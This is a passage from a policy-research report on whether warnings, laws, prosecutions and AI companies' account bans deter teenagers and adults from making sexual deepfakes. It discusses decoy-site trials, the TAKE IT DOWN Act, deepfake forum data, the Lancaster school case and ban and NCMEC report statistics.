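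Most AI misuse does not meet the second condition. Nudify apps are plentiful and easy to find, so a boy whose first app refuses him can try another, just as someone who lives a few miles from a state with no waiting period can buy there. Studies of AI tools themselves would be needed to show how many users switch after a refusal. The booter evidence suggests, though, that closing one nudify service would have little lasting effect, and that making the whole category harder to find would work better.

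App stores, search engines and social media play roughly the role for nudify services that HackForums played for booters, and the makers in Thorn's research said they had found their tools there. Search engines can remove such services, as Google's results show: Vu and colleagues report that booters almost disappeared from them after requests from the National Crime Agency in 2024, though they did not measure whether attacks fell as a result. An obstacle of this kind would have to stay in place, because a new group of 13-year-olds will start looking each year.

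## Do warnings at the moment of the request work?

A warning page delays the user for only a few seconds, but it can also remind him of the consequences just before he acts. In the model, it adds a little friction (f) and may raise his perceived chance of punishment (p).

Most research on such warnings concerns people who look for sexual images of children. Google has shown them warnings since 2013. Many of these people are adults, and some are committed offenders, so the findings apply only loosely to a curious 15-year-old.

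### Three trials with decoy websites

A team led by Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, built a working fitness website called GetFit and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. The site carried a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger, as a legal stand-in for images of children. Some visitors who clicked the advertisement went straight to a landing page with buttons to enter or exit, while others first had to get past a full-screen warning. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, and those who chose to enter saw only a maintenance notice.

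In the first trial, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues randomly assigned 419 people to see one of four warnings or none. Two warnings were about harm, one to viewers, who might become aroused by children, and the other to the women in the pictures. A third read "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" (an IP address identifies an internet connection). The fourth said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. Between 38% and 52% of people who saw a warning turned back, depending on the warning, compared with 27% of those who saw none. The two warnings about the law worked best.

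The second trial is the closest to deepfake abuse. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) used a bait site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the 528 people who clicked, some saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Others saw the same text with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads a picture and police arrest him.

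In the third trial, reported in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) used the "barely legal" bait again, with 474 men aged 18 to 30. They compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic messages, which encourage people to seek help.

| Trial | What people saw first | Number of people | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
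| First | No warning | 100 | 73% |
| First | Harm to viewers | 74 | Between 51% and 62% |
| First | Harm to the women shown | 65 | Between 51% and 62% |
| First | Police can trace users | 81 | About 51% |
| First | Possibly illegal | 99 | 48% |
| Second | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Second | Text about the law | 177 | 43% |
| Second | Same text with animation | 249 | 38% |
| Third | No warning | 100 | About 73% |
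| Third | Deterrent message with picture | 117 | 35% |
| Third | Therapeutic message | 120 | About 40% |
| Third | Therapeutic message with picture | 137 | 47% |

(The approximate figures follow from the odds ratios that the papers report.)

In the second trial, 177 people saw the warning page. About 106 of them would have tried to enter if it had made no difference, but only 76 did, so the warning stopped nearly three in ten of those who would otherwise have tried. The best warning in the third trial stopped about half. Adding pictures or animation had no further effect that the trials could distinguish from chance.

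These are large effects for a page that costs almost nothing to show. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime-prevention programmes, rates the warnings "Effective". But the three trials may not be fully independent. The odds ratios in the third imply that 73 of the 100 men in its control group tried to enter, the same numbers as in the first. If the two trials shared a control group, and the men in it happened to be unusually eager to enter, both results would be inflated.

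The trials also measured clicks rather than crimes. Nobody in the second trial uploaded a picture, and Prichard and his co-authors accept that some visitors may only have been curious about the pornography. A warning that deters people from browsing a website may do less to deter someone who already has a classmate's photograph ready to upload.

### Was it the message or the extra page?

In all three trials, the control group went straight to the landing page. The other groups read a warning and had to click through an extra page, so either the warning or the extra step could have stopped them.

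The counts from the second trial show how much this could matter. Six of the 102 controls never reached the landing page, and Prichard and colleagues suggest that a slow connection may have made them wait a few seconds and lose interest. Of the 96 who arrived, 35 (36%) left without entering. If the researchers had put a blank page with the same two buttons before the landing page, and 36% had left there too, about 41% of those who reached the blank page would have passed both pages, close to the 43% and 38% in the warned groups.

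A blank page would probably have turned away fewer people than that, because many of those who left at the first page would have left at the second anyway. In the warned groups, about 80% of the people who continued past the warning then clicked to enter, compared with 64% of the controls who reached the same landing page, so the warning seems to have already removed many of the undecided. Still, the calculation shows that the extra page could account for much of the effect.

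All four warnings in the first trial added the same extra page, so they should have worked equally well if only the page mattered. The warnings about police and the law did better than those about harm, but the groups had only 65 to 99 people each, so the difference could be due to chance. None of the warnings was neutral, because all four opened with the same sentence telling visitors that the women on the site might look under age.

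The third trial makes fear of punishment look less important. The therapeutic message without a picture stopped nearly as many men as the deterrent one. Perhaps both messages made the men see the material as shameful, or perhaps any interruption would have worked.

In a randomised experiment that Katsaros and colleagues published in 2022, Twitter asked users who were about to post something offensive to pause and reconsider, without threatening punishment. Users who received these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who didn't, partly because they wrote fewer offensive tweets later on. This suggests that a pause can help even without a threat of punishment. But Twitter also told these users that their tweet might be offensive, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

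*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial with a more neutral page. The researchers worked with Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms associated with sexual images of children, and shows a page that links to an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in autumn 2025, the researchers varied only the text on that page. Eight versions tried to persuade the searcher, for example by mentioning arrest or harm to children, and the ninth simply described the programme.

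On the seven days when Ahmia chose the message at random for each search, 12.2% of the pages with the neutral message led to a click on a help link. All eight persuasive messages had higher click rates. The highest, about 20%, was for the message that searching adds to the harm children suffer. But the messages had no detectable effect on how much people searched for illegal material. Blocked searches made up about the same share of all searches on days with a threat of arrest as on days with the neutral message.

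This is the best evidence that the wording of a threat adds little deterrence once an obstacle is in place, but it has weaknesses. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so the researchers could look only at daily totals, which include people who had not yet seen that day's message. The margins of error are wide enough that some messages may have cut blocked searches by about 15% compared with the neutral text. Tor users also have good reason to doubt that police can trace them. Even the neutral page described a programme to help people stop viewing sexual images of children, which implies that searchers should stop.

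The Ahmia study also shows that friction can keep users from reaching help. Before the experiment, the warning page offered several panels of options, and only 8.7% of warnings led to a click on a help link. The new layout, which put a single programme first, raised the rate to 12.2% even with the neutral text. Simplifying the page may therefore explain about half of the overall rise to 15.7%.

Google's experience suggests that changing a warning's message can reduce searches for child sexual abuse material a little. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied a box that appears above the results when someone seems to be looking for this material, in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*. The old version mainly told people how to report the material. In February 2025, Google introduced a new version in nine countries, which emphasised the consequences of searching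 and linked to confidential help. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, compared almost 700,000 search sessions in those countries with sessions in five countries that had no box.

After the change, the share of sessions with a second such search was 3.8 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected without it (margin of error 2.6 to 5.0). Neither version of the box made users click through anything, so extra friction is an unlikely explanation. But Google changed the wording, layout and links together, so the threat of consequences may not have caused the drop. The study also had only three weeks of data from before the change. Because it compared two warnings, the effect of showing a warning rather than none could be larger.

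None of these studies compared a blank page with no page, so none measured the effect of the obstacle alone. Such a control isn't hard to design. In *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention*, an online survey experiment, the control group also had to stay on a page for at least 30 seconds, although its participants were answering questions rather than trying to reach a website.

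### Eighteen months on Pornhub

Since early 2021, people in the UK who search the pornography site Pornhub for terms associated with child abuse have seen a warning. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a chatbot with pre-written replies that directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined the results up to August 2023.

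Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times. Users asked it for more information about help 1,656 times, or about once in every 1,700 displays. The chatbot led to 490 visits to the helpline's website, and staff identified 68 calls or chats that it had probably prompted. Over the same period, searches for illegal material became a smaller share of all searches on the site.

There was no control group, so the fall could have had other causes. The data also begin in July 2021, after the first warning had appeared, so they can't show how much people searched before there was any warning. A small natural experiment provides weak evidence that the chatbot had an effect. In July 2022, with the chatbot running, 0.080% of searches triggered a warning, compared with 0.088% in July 2023, when it was switched off for most of the month. But Pornhub had also changed the text of the warning twice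 that spring and summer, and after the chatbot returned, the rate was not detectably different from the rate before its launch.

The evaluation found that about 82% of sessions with a warning had only one. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says that a single warning was enough to deter these users, but the evaluation can't show how many would have searched only once anyway. The list of terms included ordinary words such as "kid", and one user told the chatbot, "I accidently searched child how do I get off this". A second search would also have been pointless for many people, because the site had blocked the first. Most stayed to watch legal videos, and the evaluators acknowledge that some may have looked for illegal ones elsewhere.

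It is generally hard to tell from the search engine and pornography site results why people stopped searching. Pornhub, Google and Ahmia combine a warning with a refusal, so a person who stops may have been frightened, ashamed or convinced that the site had nothing for them. In the decoy trials, by contrast, a user could ignore the warning and continue.

The effect of reThink also weakened, most clearly after the first three months. Requests for help fell faster than the number of times the message was shown. Scanlan and colleagues think this was mainly because many users were returning and had already seen the message. They suggest changing its appearance from time to time. If users were also learning that nothing happened after a warning, changing the message would not help for long.

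Callers to the helpline reacted differently to the same warning page. Some panicked after a single warning and feared that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Their perceived risk of punishment must have risen far more than the few points that an arrest added for the young offenders in the Pathways study. Others called to ask how to get rid of the warning. In about 5,600 sessions, there was no sign that repeated warnings had reduced searching.

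Arrested offenders tend to describe warnings as useless. In interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most offenders said they had never seen an online warning, and the rest said they had closed or ignored it. "I carried on," one recalled. But interviews with people who have been arrested will miss those who turned back after a warning. The results were more favourable in *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by the Finnish charity Protect Children, which surveyed over 6,000 people who were searching for such material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. That figure doesn't show how many stopped, because it would include people who reflected and then searched again.

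### Would a warning work in an AI tool?

None of these studies tested a warning inside a generative model or on searches for nudify services. Umbach and colleagues review earlier work on warnings on social media, search engines and pornography sites, but describe no evaluation of one in an AI tool. Any estimate of how well warnings deter people from making deepfakes therefore has to rely on analogy with other settings.

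The second decoy trial is the most useful guide, because it involved sexual pictures of women and a short statement of the law. A similar statement could help where teenagers wrongly believe that making a deepfake nude is legal, much as the British advertisements about booters may have kept some newcomers away. It would give these teenagers a new reason to stop, but those who already know the law and have repeatedly ignored it would learn nothing from it.

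Whether teenagers would believe the warning is less certain. For legal and ethical reasons, Prichard and his colleagues could not recruit anyone under 18. They cite a 2011 thesis in which adolescents had less faith than adults in a warning that "police may be called", perhaps because they knew enough about technology to doubt it. Prichard and his colleagues argue that their own warning would avoid this problem because it only states the law. That seems plausible for a sentence such as "making a nude of a real person is a crime", where that is true. A claim that police are watching would be riskier, especially if a boy's friends have all used the same app without trouble. A threat to suspend his account might be easier to believe, because the company can do that itself.

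The harder problem is finding a company that will show the warning. Nudify services earn money from the people a warning would turn away. The large AI companies can add one, but if their models already refuse to undress a real person, the warning only accompanies a refusal, as on Ahmia. Search engines and app stores are better placed, because a boy may use them to find a service before he has a favourite tool. They could also run the missing experiment. An app store could randomly assign users who search for nudify apps to see the usual results, a blank page with a button to continue, or a warning with the same button. Comparing how many in each group install such an app would separate the effect of the message from that of the interruption, though it would miss anyone who went to a website instead.

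A messaging app could show a warning later, when someone is about to send the picture. The image already exists by then, but the warning can still prevent much of the harm, since most people in Thorn's survey who had made such images had shared them. The sender may also find a warning more credible then, because he is about to give other people proof of what he did.

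## Have criminal laws and prosecutions reduced misuse?

A warning page can truthfully tell users that making a fake nude is a crime only if it is one where they live. It is a crime in England and Wales. American federal law makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an adult, but not to make one and keep it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems in detail.

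### The penalties on paper

The main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions, which took effect immediately, make it an offence to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online, or to threaten to do so, whether the image is real or an AI fake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor up to three. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

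If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. If the victim is under 18, they must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the victim, or to arouse someone. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

The Act doesn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service warns that a court might not count a picture sent to one person by direct message as published. At least one federal court has interpreted publishing more broadly, in a case about a different law. This matters for teenagers, who often share fakes privately.

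Under older laws, creating or distributing an AI-made sexual image of a real, identifiable child can be a federal crime. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, mentions an August 2026 appeals ruling that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made abuse images at home if the child in them doesn't exist. The ruling would not protect a boy who makes a fake sexual image of a real classmate.

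By March 2026, 46 states had also passed their own laws on deepfakes, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen. For example, under amendments to Pennsylvania law that took effect on 20 December 2024, possessing or passing on AI-made child sexual abuse material is a third-degree felony, according to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office. Spreading an artificial sexual depiction of a minor to harass, annoy or alarm someone is a first-degree misdemeanour.

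The law in England and Wales applies earlier, before an image is shared. It is an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a synthetic one without consent. For images of children, a law from 1978 covers realistic fakes as "pseudo-photographs". A 2026 Act also bans tools made for producing intimate fakes. A person who never shows the image to anyone can therefore be guilty, but can be prosecuted only if someone discovers it.

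These maximum sentences are a poor guide to what a 15-year-old can expect, because his case will usually go to a juvenile court. Charges also vary widely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026) describes three school cases in Pennsylvania. In the Radnor district, police charged one juvenile with harassment. In Council Rock, two faced charges of unlawfully disseminating sexually explicit material by a minor. In Lancaster County, two boys admitted 59 felony counts each. The facts may justify the differences, but the first two cases are confidential, so other teenagers can't learn the usual penalty from them.

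### The first federal conviction

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. He is believed to be the first person convicted under the Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nudes, sent a fake video of one woman to her co-workers, and threatened to circulate images of others unless their mothers sent him nude photographs. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

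The new offence carries two or three years at most, so it can account for very little of that sentence. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

He is also far from an impulsive user. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models. Cole recounts that local police brought misdemeanour charges in January 2025 and again in April, and that he kept harassing women after both. He stopped only when he was arrested on federal charges in June, a month after the Act became law. Prison will keep him from doing it again for years, which is a good reason for the sentence, but nothing in his case suggests that the threat of punishment restrained him.

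### Deepfake forums after the Act

We can't tell from a single offender whether the Act deterred other people. The best available test is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025). The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and the president had promised to sign it, so anyone following the news knew it was coming. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a "critical service provider". Nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one shock and examined what happened on three other sites.

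One of the three sites was 4chan, an anonymous message board, where the researchers studied a section called Adult Requests. They withheld the names of the other two to avoid advertising them. Site A is a forum with a section for deepfakes, and Site B is an image board where users label their own uploads. The researchers counted weekly posts over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. On Sites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, defined as people who had posted nothing in the previous two months.

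Comparing posts before and after April would not be enough, because a whole site can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site. In a hypothetical example, if the number of deepfake posts had matched 60% of one section's posts plus 40% of another's until April, the same formula would give the number expected afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and expected numbers.

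To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that section. The deepfake section ranks first if it departed from its expected level more sharply than all the others did.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
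| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The 737 extra posts in Site A's deepfake section equal about half its weekly average of roughly 1,500 over the whole period. On 4chan the increase was about a third of the average, and in Site B's "AI-generated" section it was a little over a tenth. Only "Celebrities" fell, and that could easily be chance. With only ten sections to compare on 4chan, the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.100.

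The 4chan figures are the most relevant to ordinary victims. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Users often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate, and most targets seemed to be private individuals.

The study is good evidence that the Act's passage did not cause a visible collapse in deepfake posting. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's occasional claim that the Act or the closure caused an increase. Posts on Site A began to diverge from the expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have been anticipating the Act, or reacting to a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act on 16 March, or neither. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, so its post count was still recovering when the Act passed. Site B's "AI-generated" label was fairly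 new and covers any AI-made pornography, including pictures of people who don't exist. Users could also have switched labels to avoid attention, which might explain the fall in "Celebrities".

Another problem is that the synthetic control assumes that, without the Act, deepfakes would have kept pace with other content on each site. Image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025, so deepfakes might have grown faster than other pornography anyway. If so, the Act could have slowed the growth and the study would still show an increase.

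Displacement from MrDeepfakes probably explains only part of the rise. That site averaged roughly 130 posts a week over its seven years (about 48,700 in total), while weekly posts on Site A alone rose by several times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, most of the new posts must have come from people who had not been posting there.

The study also covered a period when no one was visibly enforcing the law. The researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the three sites. Site A seems to ignore removal requests, and 4chan's threads disappear within days anyway. The data end nearly eight months before the 48-hour removal duty began and six months before Strahler's conviction. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that for many users "awareness exists, but deterrence does not", but they didn't ask users what they knew about the law. Given what young offenders in the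 Pathways study learned from getting away with crimes, a few months of an unenforced law could even have reassured users.

These were also mostly committed users. Someone who registers with a specialist forum to reach its deepfake section has little in common with a boy who sees an advertisement for a nudify app. There seems to be no comparable study of teenagers, although one should be possible. States passed their laws in different years, so researchers could give teenagers in every state the same survey and check whether fewer of them made deepfakes after their own state's law passed.

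### Lancaster Country Day School

The best-documented case involving minors comes from a private school in Pennsylvania. Two 14-year-old boys collected pictures of girls from Instagram, TikTok, yearbooks and video calls and used an AI app to turn the pictures into nudes. They swapped the results in a private Discord chat. The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office counted 347 images and videos of 60 victims, of whom 59 were under 18 and 48 were students at the school.

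Other students found out in November 2023, when one of the boys posted an image in the wrong chat room, apparently by accident. A student there deleted it and removed him from the room. An anonymous tip naming a student then reached the school through Safe2Say Something, the state's tip line.

The school did not call the police. The families of 13 girls are now suing, and they allege that staff interviewed the boy, accepted his denial, and did not question other students, check any devices or tell the parents of possible victims (Bot Mutiny, *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims, and the school argues that it fulfilled its legal duties (WHP 580, *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit*, 2026). The district attorney decided against charging staff, because Pennsylvania's reporting law did not require them to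 report this kind of harm by one child to another. In November 2025 the state Senate passed a bill to change that.

The boys kept making images until May 2024. The school then received more information, and parents went to the police (on 29 May, according to the lawsuit). Prosecutors announced charges on 5 December, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024). Pennsylvania's new deepfake provisions would not take effect for another two weeks, so prosecutors had to use older laws.

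On 12 March 2026 both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). The juvenile court judge found them delinquent rather than convicting them as adults, although the families' lawsuit calls their admissions guilty pleas.

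The Associated Press confirmed the admissions and covered the hearing on 25 March. The judge gave each boy probation and 60 hours of community service, and barred them from contacting the victims (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). If they stay out of trouble, they can have the case expunged after two years. The judge said adults would probably have gone to state prison. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*, the probation lasts six months and the boys must pay $12,000 towards the victims' counselling.

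About 28 months passed between the tip and the penalty. The police investigation took roughly six of those months and the court case nearly 16. The first six months were the most harmful because the boys were still making images. No published count shows how many of the 347 files were made after the tip.

The boy whom the school questioned may have learned that he could be named in a tip, deny everything and carry on. In the Pathways data, an arrest raised a young offender's estimate of the risk most when it came early. A call to his parents and a look at his phone could have given him a similar experience after his first known mistake. Instead, he got the opposite experience, and the hearing came two years later.

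The boys do not seem to have acted purely on impulse. The app made users wait between batches of pictures, in what one boy called a "cooling off" period, and they created extra email addresses to get around it, which takes a few minutes and some determination. They may have started out of curiosity, but once it became a habit, the waiting period did not stop them.

### How often are makers caught?

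Lancaster is a single case that became famous for its size, and most deepfake makers probably face a much lower risk of punishment. No national count seems to exist of how many students have made deepfakes or how many of them schools or courts have punished, so that risk has to be estimated from partial evidence.

In Thorn's survey, 65% of makers shared the images and 34% of victims told a trusted adult. If each maker has one victim and she finds out about every shared image, an adult would hear from the victim in about 22% of cases (0.65 × 0.34). The next two figures are guesses. If half of those adults go to the school or the police, and half of those reports end in a penalty for the right person, about 5 or 6% of makers would face any consequence, well below the 30% threshold in the Pathways data.

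The true figure could be higher, because classmates also tell adults and many makers target more than one girl. If five girls know about the images and each has a 34% chance of telling an adult, the chance that at least one does is 87%. That estimate is too high because friends tend to decide together, but the risk still grows quickly as more girls find out. The true figure could also be lower, because the victims in the survey knew about the images, and Thorn points out that some victims may not. The 60 victims in Lancaster, for example, had never seen the private chat, so they could hardly have reported it.

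Shame also keeps victims silent. In Thorn's newer survey, one in five minors who had experienced an online sexual interaction told nobody, and fear of shame and judgement had grown as a reason for not telling. These interactions include much more than deepfakes, but a girl who expects classmates to laugh at a fake nude has the same reason to keep quiet.

Even when a victim speaks up, generative AI can make it harder to prove who was responsible. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Traces of Abuse*, compare a secretly filmed sex video with a synthetic one. The real video may show the couple's flat or the former partner's tattoos, and only a few people could have recorded it, whereas anyone with access to the victim's public photographs could have made the fake. They argue from four scenarios, with no data on actual investigations, and the argument applies less to schools, where an image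 often arrives in a group chat under the sender's name. They also note that police can find new evidence once they have a suspect's phone, such as the nudify app and the original photograph. In Lancaster, records from Discord revealed hundreds of files and the boys' conversations about them.

So someone who sends an image round a class may run a substantial risk of being caught, unlike someone who keeps it to himself, if the adults who hear about it act. Families don't always accept how those adults respond. In Radnor, parents asked Pennsylvania's governor for statewide standards on how schools should respond. In North Carolina, boys at a middle school face juvenile charges over AI nudes of girls aged 13 and 14, but the girls' mothers say the response of the school and community has left their daughters isolated, according to Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated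 Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026). If other girls see this, fewer of them may come forward, and people who make such images would then be less likely to be caught.

### Court or diversion?

Apart from any deterrent effect, prosecution lets somebody in authority say that victims suffered a serious wrong, which they are entitled to hear. More than 100 students and parents came to the Lancaster hearing. Victims described anxiety attacks, trouble with schoolwork and fear that the pictures would resurface, and one said she had needed trauma therapy before she could walk around her own neighbourhood. The families' lawsuit claims that when parents asked why the school hadn't acted, an administrator answered "boys will be boys". If adults do say such things, prosecutors can forcefully contradict them by bringing a felony charge.

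Prosecution could also correct mistaken beliefs, including the belief that making a deepfake nude is legal. Among teenagers in Thorn's survey who saw no harm in such images, the most common reason was that they were "not real". A well-publicised case might persuade some teenagers that making the images is illegal and harmful, even if they don't weigh up the likely punishment. But teenagers could also have learned from coverage of the Lancaster case that two boys made hundreds of images, continued for six months after a tip and got probation. A school can also explain the law to every pupil without a prosecution.

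The strongest practical reason to involve the police is that they can find out what happened, even if nobody is convicted. By the families' account, the school's inquiry ended with a denial. Detectives could search a phone and obtain a company's records, and they identified victims who did not know the images existed.

However, the trials of diverting young people from court give no reason to expect that a formal hearing would make a 14-year-old less likely to reoffend, although few participants had done anything like this to dozens of victims. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General itself notes that juvenile justice is meant to emphasise the offender's rehabilitation.

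The Lancaster outcome was close to what a diversion programme might have required, with supervision, community service, payment for counselling and a record that can be cleared. If the boys had agreed to similar terms in the summer of 2024, that would have spared everyone more than a year of proceedings. One victim told the judge "how excruciating it is to bring these feelings up again and again."

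Diversion might have produced an apology as well. Neither boy apologised in court, and both declined several chances to speak. They may have been indifferent, but defendants also have legal reasons to stay silent while a case is open, and the defence lawyer said legal questions about the charges were unresolved. But a forced apology may mean little to a victim, and some of the Lancaster victims clearly wanted the public hearing they got.

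For a first offence with one or two victims, diversion looks like the better choice, as long as it starts within weeks and the victims have a say in its terms. The choice is harder in Lancaster because of the number of girls and because the boys had already narrowly avoided consequences once. Threats, extortion or a second offence would strengthen the case for court. A prosecutor who chooses diversion can still warn a boy that another image will bring back the original charges, a personal threat like the one in Italy's pardon.

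## Do account bans and identity checks change behaviour?

The boys in Lancaster received their penalty about 28 months after the first tip. An AI company can punish a user within minutes and doesn't need a victim to come forward, because its software can check every request. In the model, this could make the chance of punishment (p) much higher than any school or police force could achieve. But the severity (S) could be low, because a banned user may be able to open another account in a minute or two.

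Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the boy in the earlier example has a 50% chance of a ban if he asks a mainstream image generator for a fake nude. If opening a new account is a nuisance he rates at 5, the threat he feels is 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75, and he ignores it. If the company can keep him out permanently and he rates that loss at 80, the threat is 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12, which is more than the 10 he would gain. An identity check could therefore stop him by making the ban hard to evade, even if it did nothing to slow him down that evening.

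A ban can be only as severe as the loss from switching to the next best service. That loss is small for a student who uses a chatbot to write essays and can move to another free one.

### From a warning to a police report

Companies usually start with penalties milder than a ban. OpenAI may warn or temporarily suspend users who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, and may permanently remove their accounts after repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also uses warnings, suspensions and bans.

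American companies that find child sexual abuse material must also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. Anthropic's policy, which the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, covers AI-generated material and counts anyone under 18 as a child. It would cover a fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate, if the company realised how old she was.

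Companies can refer threats of violence directly to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many users made threats, nobody can work out how likely such a user is to be referred.

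Even users who read the rules would have trouble estimating their risk from them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, examined the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024. Only five linked account penalties specifically to problematic content, three mentioned warnings, and five clearly explained how to appeal. ConductAtlas summarises a typical clause from OpenAI, which lets the company suspend a user and tell the police at its own discretion.

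Most people don't read the rules. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six AI services as they stood in November 2025. The terms make users solely responsible for what the model produces, at the risk of losing their accounts, but earlier research had found that consumers skip such documents because they are long and confusing. A penalty in the terms can't deter a 14-year-old who has never seen it, whereas a warning after his first forbidden request at least tells him that the company noticed.

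### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The table combines the figures in Anthropic (2025) with those for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic) and the latest period (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
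| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't mean misuse did. The latest total includes people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it or broke the terms in other ways. It also counts accounts rather than people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single network of resellers that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Banning them all would add more than 20,000 to the total but punish only one business.

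The appeals show that some bans are mistakes, but not how many. In the first half of 2026, people appealed against about 3.5% of bans. Those who didn't appeal may have been guilty, or may have found it easier to open a new account. Stronger identity checks would make mistaken bans more serious, because an innocent person couldn't just open another account.

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, doesn't give the number of bans. It does show 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. A year earlier there were 75,027, and in the first half of 2024 only 947, according to TechStory. These figures don't show how many users offended, since OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so its European figures don't show how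 many people lost access.

Few of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC are likely to concern teenagers who make fakes of classmates. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 84% came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and so misses new fakes. Anthropic's software for recognising new material led to 2,018 reports, but the company doesn't publish the users' ages.

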